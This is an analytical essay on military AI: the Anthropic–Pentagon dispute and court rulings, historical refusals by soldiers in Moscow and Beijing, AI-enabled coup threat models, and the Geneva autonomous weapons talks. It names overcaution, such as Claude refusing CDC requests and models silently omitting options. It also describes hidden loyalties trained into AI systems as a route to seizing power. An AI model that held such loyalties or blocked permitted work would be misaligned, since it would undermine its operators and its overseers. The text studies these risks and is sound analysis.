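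A general from outside Central Command did investigate separately, and submitted a first report in April. An American official told Cohen that this inquiry was meant to replace the third-stage review, and that it was taking so long because the failures went back years. That is plausible, but Central Command kept the report and let only a handful of officers see the interviews, so even commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. Two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. By contrast, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

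The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had tightened its targeting rules and was using more AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares old and new images of every site might well have detected the fence at Minab. But if CNN's sources are right, the Americans already had software that prompted them to look again, and the new checks will help only if commanders are willing to delay a strike when one of them flags a problem.

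## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

On 27 February 2026, the day before missiles hit the school in Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the company's model Claude, and American forces reportedly still used it in Iran. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon would accept no limit except the law.

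### How the talks broke down

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in one of the two lawsuits that resulted from the dispute. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

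That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and the company gave up most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months.

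On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly two days later that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

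Trump posted his order on the afternoon of the deadline. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### What the label does

The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The designation formally bars Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for sensitive information systems. The Pentagon also told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

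This is much less than Hegseth had announced. Under his post, a manufacturer that builds radars for the navy and tractors for farmers would have had to give up Claude entirely. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They even accepted that a contractor with an ordinary licence could use it to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon forbade this by other means.

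Customers might still have avoided Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had issued designations under two different laws, and challenges under one of them must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the other designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation before it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting.

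| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress enacted because it worried in 2010 that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon's systems open to attack | Section 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
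| Did the law allow the designation? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, because it needed one beforehand | Yes, because it got prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards |

The wording of the laws explains some of the disagreement. An American company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon is hardly an "adversary" as the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions used the word, for foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements", but it easily counts as "any person", the wording of the 2018 law. Henderson thought that even the 2018 law did not authorise the designation. At the hearing in May she had seen no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *Why Anthropic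 Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

The wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both were judging the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's reasoning at length. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when he rejected the clause. Katsas therefore concluded that the dispute was about a contract.

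Lin, however, thought the government had not behaved as though it really feared sabotage, and the evidence for this view was strong. In the four-page memorandum that justified the designation, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here." In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

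Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less convincingly why Hegseth went further, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier. The majority's best answer is that cancelling one contract would have left Claude inside systems that other contractors built for the Pentagon. That concern could justify the formal designation, but not the threat to companies' unrelated business.

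Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, regardless of Lin's decision on the other designation.

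### Could Anthropic disable Claude in a war?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. Any government would be right to worry if that were possible, but Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts, change a model after delivery or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. By August the government had largely dropped its argument about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

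The D.C. Circuit relied instead on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivering it. The majority found that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A supplier therefore does not need a remote switch to affect what a customer can do. Testing should catch a refusal as common as that one, but it could easily miss one that occurs only in a rare wartime situation.

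But this worry applies to every supplier, because all the leading language models have restrictions from training and none is fully predictable. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao calls the technology "a fundamental black box". If that is the danger, excluding one company leaves most of it in place. The government therefore had to argue that it could not trust Anthropic in particular, and its evidence was mostly the dispute itself.

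### Who should set the limits?

The government's better argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic sought "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) also argues for the government's side, saying that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

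As an example of what he feared, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. No commander facing incoming missiles would want to wait for a company to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy.

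The Pentagon could still use another company's model for whatever Anthropic objected to, so Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude for those uses was not quite a veto. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. Anthropic would have had a veto only if Claude were so much better than its rivals that the military could not do without it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the military had no interest in either use Anthropic ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's limits would not have blocked anything the military wanted to do, and it was fighting over the principle. But the Pentagon's restraints on autonomous weapons come mainly from its own directive, which it can rewrite, so a company that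 relied on Parnell's assurance would have had no say if the policy changed.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records of where people shop, whom they phone and what they post. The law may have tolerated this partly because no agency had enough staff to combine them. A language model could write a file on every person in a city overnight, without the agency collecting anything new. Terms allowing "all lawful uses" would then permit something that legislators never considered. This is a good reason for Congress to update the law, though Amodei's critics can fairly ask why a company should set the limits until then.

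Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He told Michael that Claude could not yet do the job dependably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models fail rather than from second-guessing the military. A company can warn a customer about its product's limits without claiming authority over the customer. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose, which suggests that better test results alone might not have changed its mind.

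The limits were also narrow. They protected Americans but not foreigners from mass surveillance, and they allowed Claude to help with targeting as long as a person made the final decision. A promise like Anthropic's would not have helped the people of Gaza, whose phone calls were stored on Microsoft's servers.

Many people with no stake in Anthropic supported it in Washington, including former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. They were presumably worried mainly about what the government could do to the next company. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk.

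### What rivals accepted

In January Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Suppliers who signed after that presumably accepted it. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater", though he had an obvious reason to belittle a rival's contract.

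Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise in the contract to limit its use of Claude, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing such a promise. The monitor on the Pentagon's version of Claude could score how risky a request seemed, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the promise, Anthropic might never have found out, whereas Microsoft learned from journalists what its Israeli customer was storing.

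A safety layer is usually software that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. If OpenAI's works like that, it could interrupt an operation more easily than Anthropic's clause could, and the Pentagon should have found it more alarming. If it blocks nothing that the Pentagon considers lawful, Amodei's description seems fair. Either way, a supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" has given up its grounds for objecting, which may have mattered more to Hegseth than the software.

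### Decision sovereignty

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that keeping a person in the loop is not enough for a state to control its own decisions. Suppose a naval officer asks a model for ways to stop a ship carrying weapons. The model suggests boarding it, blocking the harbour or disabling the engine, but leaves out sinking the ship because its supplier trained it to avoid such suggestions. The officer picks boarding and an admiral approves. The choice may be excellent, but nobody in the navy decided against sinking the ship or even knew that the option was missing. The officer would at least have seen an outright refusal, like those at the disease-control agency.

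Wei and Shu call what the navy has lost decision sovereignty, and divide it into six kinds of control. On the facts in Lin's ruling, the Pentagon had most of them:

| Kind of control | What it covers | Who had it over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon, except for the two banned uses |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer gets each task | Presumably the Pentagon and its contractors |
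| Version | When to adopt, keep or replace a model | The Pentagon approved each model, but only Anthropic could train a new one |
| Constraint | What the model refuses to do | Largely Anthropic, through training and the contract |
| Audit | Records of what the model did and why | The Pentagon had the prompts, but nobody could fully explain the answers |
| Action | Final approval | The Pentagon |

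They propose putting the state's own software between the model and the commanders. It would send tasks to different models, apply the state's rules, keep records and let the military replace any supplier without rebuilding everything else. The proposal is purely conceptual, and they keep the workings of their own design secret. The software would have reduced the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. Asking two companies' models the same question might also reveal that one had left out an option, unless both had learned to leave out the same one.

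Decision sovereignty also belongs to the state, not to the officer or anyone the state governs. If the ministry's software, rather than the supplier's training, removed the fourth option, the officer would know no more than before. And a government that wanted to watch all its citizens could do so more easily if it could replace models whenever a supplier objected or a model itself refused to help someone seize power.

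### An unreliable model in anyone's hands

The dispute was mostly about which people should control Claude, but both sides also relied on the claim that nobody controls it completely. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to choose whom to kill. At the May hearing, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude it. If they are right, the Pentagon cannot solve this problem by winning the contract dispute. Even if it bought a rival's model without restrictions on use, gave it lawful orders and put it in charge of armed drones, the model might still mistake a farmer's pipe for a rifle.

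The Pentagon could answer that having permission for all lawful uses doesn't mean it plans to carry them out, and that its own testing would keep an unreliable model away from weapons. That answer is reasonable if commanders wait for the tests and act on the results. Before the Minab strike, they reportedly did not act on warnings about old data.

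## Armed force that does not depend on soldiers' consent

Anthropic refused a customer that could buy from its rivals instead. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may have nobody else to send, and this has sometimes protected the crowd. Armed machines could remove that protection. The argument has four steps:

1. A ruler who wants to seize or keep power by force needs many people to carry out the violence.
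2. Some of those people sometimes refuse.
3. Machines need not refuse.
4. A ruler with enough armed machines therefore needs fewer people's consent.

Wiener warned that machines could help a small group control everyone else. Armed force that does not depend on soldiers' consent is one way this might happen, even if no machine malfunctions or has aims of its own. The claim about refusal is the easiest to check, because soldiers were refusing orders long before there were computers.

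### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of Soviet officials led by Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service, trapped President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have loosened central control over the Soviet republics. The next morning they announced that Gorbachev was ill, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building. Meduza's *Questions about the failed 1991 Soviet coup* (2021) cites some estimates that several hundred thousand people had gathered outside the building by the evening of 20 August.

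The plotters were relying on Alpha, the KGB's counter-terrorist unit, to take the building. Its commander, Viktor Karpukhin, later said the assault would have taken less than half an hour but killed a great many people. Alpha never attacked, the army left the city on 21 August, and the coup collapsed.

Yeltsin gave the heroic version a few days later, in an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*. He said that superiors had threatened about 20 Alpha commanders, one by one, with court-martial and execution, and that every one refused. The attack slipped from 6 p.m. to 8, 10, 1 a.m. and then 3 a.m. Alpha's officers told a similar story. When they asked who had given the order, they heard only that it came from the government, and their men said they would not go there to kill people.

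Other evidence complicates this. Sergei Stepashin, who led a state inquiry into the KGB, testified in February 1992 that nobody had given the final order to storm the building. He also described a great deal of quiet sabotage in his testimony, which the *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* reproduces. For example, the KGB had a list of about 40 people to detain on the first day, but its officers detained only a few.

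*The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) finds that the top commanders obeyed nearly every order they received, and that none of the generals who met on 20 August to plan the assault refused to take part. On this account the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, halted the troops because he learned how big the crowd was and feared a massacre, or even a civil war. It is hard to establish who refused which orders. The paratroop commander, Pavel Grachev, for example, claimed to have rejected an order to arrest Yeltsin on 19 August, but testified that he kept his doubts to himself at the planning meeting the next day.

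These accounts can be partly reconciled if Alpha's officers refused when they heard the plan, so that the final order never came. But everyone involved had a reason to embellish their account once the coup had failed. Other Alpha officers say that Karpukhin at first meant to obey, according to The Irish Times' *KGB general who refused to obey orders and arrest Yeltsin*.

Their motives were mixed too. Golts (2011), in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, argues that the officers mostly distrusted the plotters and expected to take the blame. After soldiers broke up a peaceful demonstration in Tbilisi in 1989, the Soviet leadership had made the local commander a scapegoat, and the plotters of 1991 would not put their orders in writing. Alpha had taken part in a deadly assault in Lithuania seven months before the coup. Two years after the coup, troops shelled the same parliament building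 on Yeltsin's orders, as a journalist who lived in Moscow during the coup recalls in The Lamp's *Fireworks in Daylight*.

Robert Service's *The August Coup* treats the failed coup of August 1991 as the key moment in the Soviet collapse. In a review of the book, *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, Sebestyen (2026) writes that the army's refusal to fire guaranteed the plot's failure. That seems fair if "refusal" includes officers who never received an order to fire because their superiors doubted that they would obey it. Refusing to fire protects a crowd whether the motive is conscience, fear or self-interest, and a machine has none of these motives.

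### Beijing, May and June 1989

Two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused much more clearly, but his refusal achieved much less. He commanded the 38th Group Army, which China's leaders wanted to use against the pro-democracy protests in Beijing. A six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online in November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990.

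According to the trial record in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu's superiors told him on 18 May 1989 to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing, with weapons and ammunition. Xu had been in hospital with a kidney stone and could probably have pleaded illness, but he went to the meeting and objected. He said that the protests were a mass political movement that called for a political solution, and that nobody could separate good people from bad in such a crowd. He warned that anyone who carried out the order might become a sinner in the eyes of history, and added that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

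They insisted that he at least pass the order on. Xu telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, said he would not command the operation, and left the others to work out how to carry it out. At his trial he stressed that he had not obstructed his unit. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and asked the court to distinguish it from inciting a rebellion. Xu went to prison for five years, a sentence that *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient.

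The 38th went into Beijing without the general but with all 15,000 soldiers. On the night of 3 June and the following morning, soldiers killed at least hundreds of people there.

### Ten units

The difference between the two cases depends partly on how many units a plan can do without and whether refusals spread. For example, if a plan needs ten units and each obeys with probability 0.9, whatever the others do, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the plan will probably fail. Someone who controls ten machine units that always obey doesn't face this risk.

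But soldiers watch each other. If all ten units do whatever the first one does, the chance that they all obey rises to 90 percent, and the machines' advantage shrinks from 65 percentage points to 10. The table also covers a plan that would work if any seven of the ten units obeyed.

| How the units decide | Chance of success if the plan needs all ten | Chance of success if it needs any seven |
|---|---|---|
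| Each decides alone | 35% | 99% |
| Half the time they all copy the first | 62% | 94% |
| They always copy the first | 90% | 90% |
| Machines that always obey | 100% | 100% |

When units copy each other's decisions, this helps a plotter who needs every unit but hurts one who has units to spare. Moscow looks more like the first case, because Karpukhin believed that the KGB could not proceed without him. Beijing looks more like the second. Xu's notes from the meeting mention 50,000 troops, and his superiors needed only another officer to lead his share of them. His refusal could have stopped the operation only if other commanders had copied it. The prosecutors seem to have worried that they would, because they read out foreign news reports of his refusal and leaflets from the square that called him a hero.

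Soldiers' tendency to copy one another also explains some of Yeltsin's success. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that in a coup, soldiers tend to back whichever side they expect other soldiers to back, even if they dislike it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports his view that the plotters of 1991 were much stronger than Yeltsin's supporters, who made up for this with misinformation. Armed machines don't choose a side based on radio reports of who is winning, unless someone has designed them to.

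Machines would also let a plotter test in secret whether his force would obey, an advantage missing from the table. If Kryuchkov had asked his officers in July whether they would storm the parliament in August, he would have given the plot away. The owner of a machine could privately run its software through a simulated assault a thousand times, and change the software if it did not attack.

### Three routes to a coup

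*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems that can do most of what soldiers, officials and engineers do. It describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy. Davidson also discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

AI could help a leader or small group seize power in three ways. In the first, a head of government or a military commander openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. In the second, someone at an AI company trains a hidden loyalty into its systems, which pass the army's tests, go into service and later act for whoever trained them. In the third, a few people in a company or government keep for themselves an AI that is far better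 than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. They can then plan without a large staff, whose members might talk to a journalist.

The paper's account of how coups work rests on history, but much of the rest assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly all the relevant work, that armies will come to depend on it, and that the plotters' opponents will have nothing comparable. Nobody has yet staged a coup this way. Language models have improved quickly since the paper came out, so a plot that relies on AI for planning and hacking now seems less remote. Using machines to hold a parliament building against a crowd still seems a long way off. Even in Ukraine, where armies have the strongest reasons to replace soldiers, people still fly most of the drones.

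METR had doubts about Anthropic's methods for assessing even accidental misalignment, and a loyalty that a skilled engineer had deliberately hidden would presumably be harder to find.

### States that stop needing their citizens

A coup happens at a particular moment, when someone can refuse to take part. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process that requires no plot. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. If AI takes over these functions, a government loses little by ignoring people. Elections might continue, but a security service with AI could predict and prevent unrest, so the government would risk less by taking away civil liberties.

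They compare this to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, takes the comparison further, listing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and asserting that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money on keeping citizens content. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. These cases suggest that people without economic leverage may still live well, though at their rulers' discretion, and that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the wealth arrives.

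The proposed tax is meant to take advantage of that order, since governments would pass it while they still need voters. It could pay for people's living costs after AI had taken their jobs. But it would not restore their power to withhold their labour, and a later government that no longer needed them could repeal it.

### Machines still need people

Armed machines still need people to charge the batteries, replace the tracks, load the ammunition and run the network. Ten armed vehicles might always obey but depend on four independent crews of technicians. If each crew is willing to help with probability 0.9, the plotter has about a 66 percent chance of getting all the help the plan needs. That is far from certain, but much better than the 35 percent chance if the plan depended on ten such crews.

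Technicians may also be easier to manage than soldiers. There are fewer of them, so a ruler can choose them carefully and pay them well. They also work further from the killing. Alpha's men knew what they would have to do inside the building, but a technician who charges a vehicle's battery may not know where the vehicle will be sent. The objection weakens as machines take over more of this work.

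Opponents could also jam or hack the machines. Jamming works less well against weapons with terminal guidance. Hacking might be more useful, since anyone who broke into the control system could perhaps stop the whole force at once. But few people in a crowd could do that, whereas in 1991 anyone could walk up to a tank and talk to the crew. Russian parliamentarians did this when they blocked a convoy near Moscow's ring road.

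A more troubling objection is that soldiers' consent has not been much of a safeguard. Soviet troops shot demonstrators at Novocherkassk in 1962, Xu's soldiers obeyed other officers, and the drone pilots in Kherson attacked people they could see clearly. Machines with a rule against firing on unarmed people would have done better, but commanders would choose the machines' rules, as they did for the drones in Kherson.

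The risk of refusal can also restrain rulers even if soldiers rarely refuse. A ruler who sees a one in ten chance of mutiny may not order a massacre, and historians cannot count the massacres prevented this way. Machines would remove the fear of mutiny but not every reason for restraint. Yazov also feared a bloodbath and a civil war, and he might have halted an army of robots for the same reasons.

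### Machines that can say no

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most powerful capabilities with several parties. They want governments to oversee the companies, limit their own uses of AI and buy from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers is meant to restore some of the independence that separate army units had. If a plot needed machines from three suppliers, and each supplier's machines had a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them would obey would be about 73 percent. This assumes that the three systems don't share the same weaknesses and that no single office controls them all.

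Another remedy is to build AI that obeys the law and refuses illegal orders, as a good soldier should. Moscow and Beijing would both have been hard tests for it. The plotters in Moscow included the vice-president, who claimed to be acting for a sick president. A machine that got all its information from them might have treated the order as legal. In Beijing, the government had the constitutional power to impose martial law on parts of the city. Xu suggested that the national legislature could discuss such a serious step, but the court convicted him of disobeying a martial law order. A law-following machine might well have sent the troops he refused to lead, though it could still have refused to shoot unarmed people once the troops were there.

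Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that the company uses in training, relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed. Claude should refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the power was gained by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether those using it are acting openly. In Moscow, these questions would have been a better guide than the letter of the law, because the plotters had locked up the president and were lying about his health.

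However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a government could ask for a specialised one or go to another company. It also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, so Claude may decline a task but shouldn't sabotage its operators or resist retraining. Xu acted similarly. He refused to command the operation, but he passed on the order and did not obstruct anyone, and his superiors found someone else. Plotters who had stolen a copy of the model could try to retrain it not to refuse.

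A stronger kind of refusal would bring back the fear of control by machines. If one model ran most of an army's weapons, its refusal would matter far more than any soldier's, since every copy might refuse at once. The model could be wrong, or an enemy could deceive it with forged evidence that a lawful order was a coup. The Pentagon's complaint that suppliers' restrictions might fail its troops in the middle of an operation would then be reasonable. The danger of a mistaken refusal depends largely on the situations in which the machine can refuse. A mistaken refusal to act against a government's own citizens usually causes some delay, and the government can send people instead, but a mistaken refusal when a missile is about to hit a ship could kill the crew.

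Replacing soldiers who can refuse orders with machines that can't is also risky for the ruler. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the machines turned out to have aims of their own, a ruler who had already dismissed the soldiers would have nobody to send against them.

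## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

An AI company can train a model to refuse illegal orders, but a government that dislikes the refusals can use a different model. A treaty would bind the governments themselves. Their diplomats have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing the rules, but did not decide whether they would be legally binding.

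### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 member states. Members can add protocols that ban or restrict weapons they consider indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. They last added one in 2003, on explosives left behind after wars. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2013 the members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which the members set up a formal expert group. The Red Cross and several campaign groups wanted the December 2021 review conference to start work on a treaty, but the governments agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’*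 (2021).

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty by 2026. A month later the CCW members gave the expert group until 2026 to draw up the elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and voluntary guidelines. The group would meet for ten days a year and adopt its report by consensus. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called this the lowest common denominator in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

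The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave it a draft text in 2024 and kept revising it until the members adopted a final version on 4 September 2026. The next week he told a preparatory meeting that this was "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

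Support for a treaty grew quickly in the last year of this work. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

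*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also cites a survey in which 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a treaty. People who want a ban and people who would settle for a few safeguards could both support "control". An earlier Ipsos poll in 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons. But someone can support a treaty and still want their own army to have the weapons if the enemy has them.

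### Two years to write an instrument

The review conference opened on 16 November with several plans for what should come next. The American plan appears in The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

| Proposed by | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiations | A draft protocol in 2027 |
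| Peru's ambassador, as chair of the responsible committee | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | A nonbinding agreement |
| Adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument whose legal status the members will settle later |

Russia delayed the conference by blocking the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). At the end of the week, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

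Under this mandate, a government that opposes binding rules will have several more chances to stop them. It can object, alone, to a paragraph, to making the text a protocol, or to adopting it at all. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule their number made no difference. The rule also affects a text long before anyone blocks it, because those who want strong rules have to weaken them to keep everyone else in the talks.

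The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". He had a point, because the members' task has moved from discussing the questions in 2013 to formulating elements in 2023 and now to writing the instrument. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

There is a serious argument for requiring consensus, since a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the armies most likely to use these weapons. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines faced the same choice in the 1990s, and they gave up on the CCW and wrote their own treaty in 1997. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave. The treaty still made landmines much harder to buy and to justify publicly. A separate treaty on autonomous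 weapons might do as well, though armies may be less willing to give up a weapon they expect to improve every year.

### What would count as control?

Almost every government in Geneva says it favours human control, but they differ on what a person would have to do to exercise it. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to circle over a forest for six hours and attack any tank they find. The commander has good reports of enemy tanks there and no sign of civilians. Four hours after launch, families fleeing a nearby town drive into the forest on tractors.

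The draft that the expert group considered at its last session went into some detail. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaigner Bonnie Docherty lists what its paragraph on human control contained:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on matters such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
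- an assurance that only a person can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

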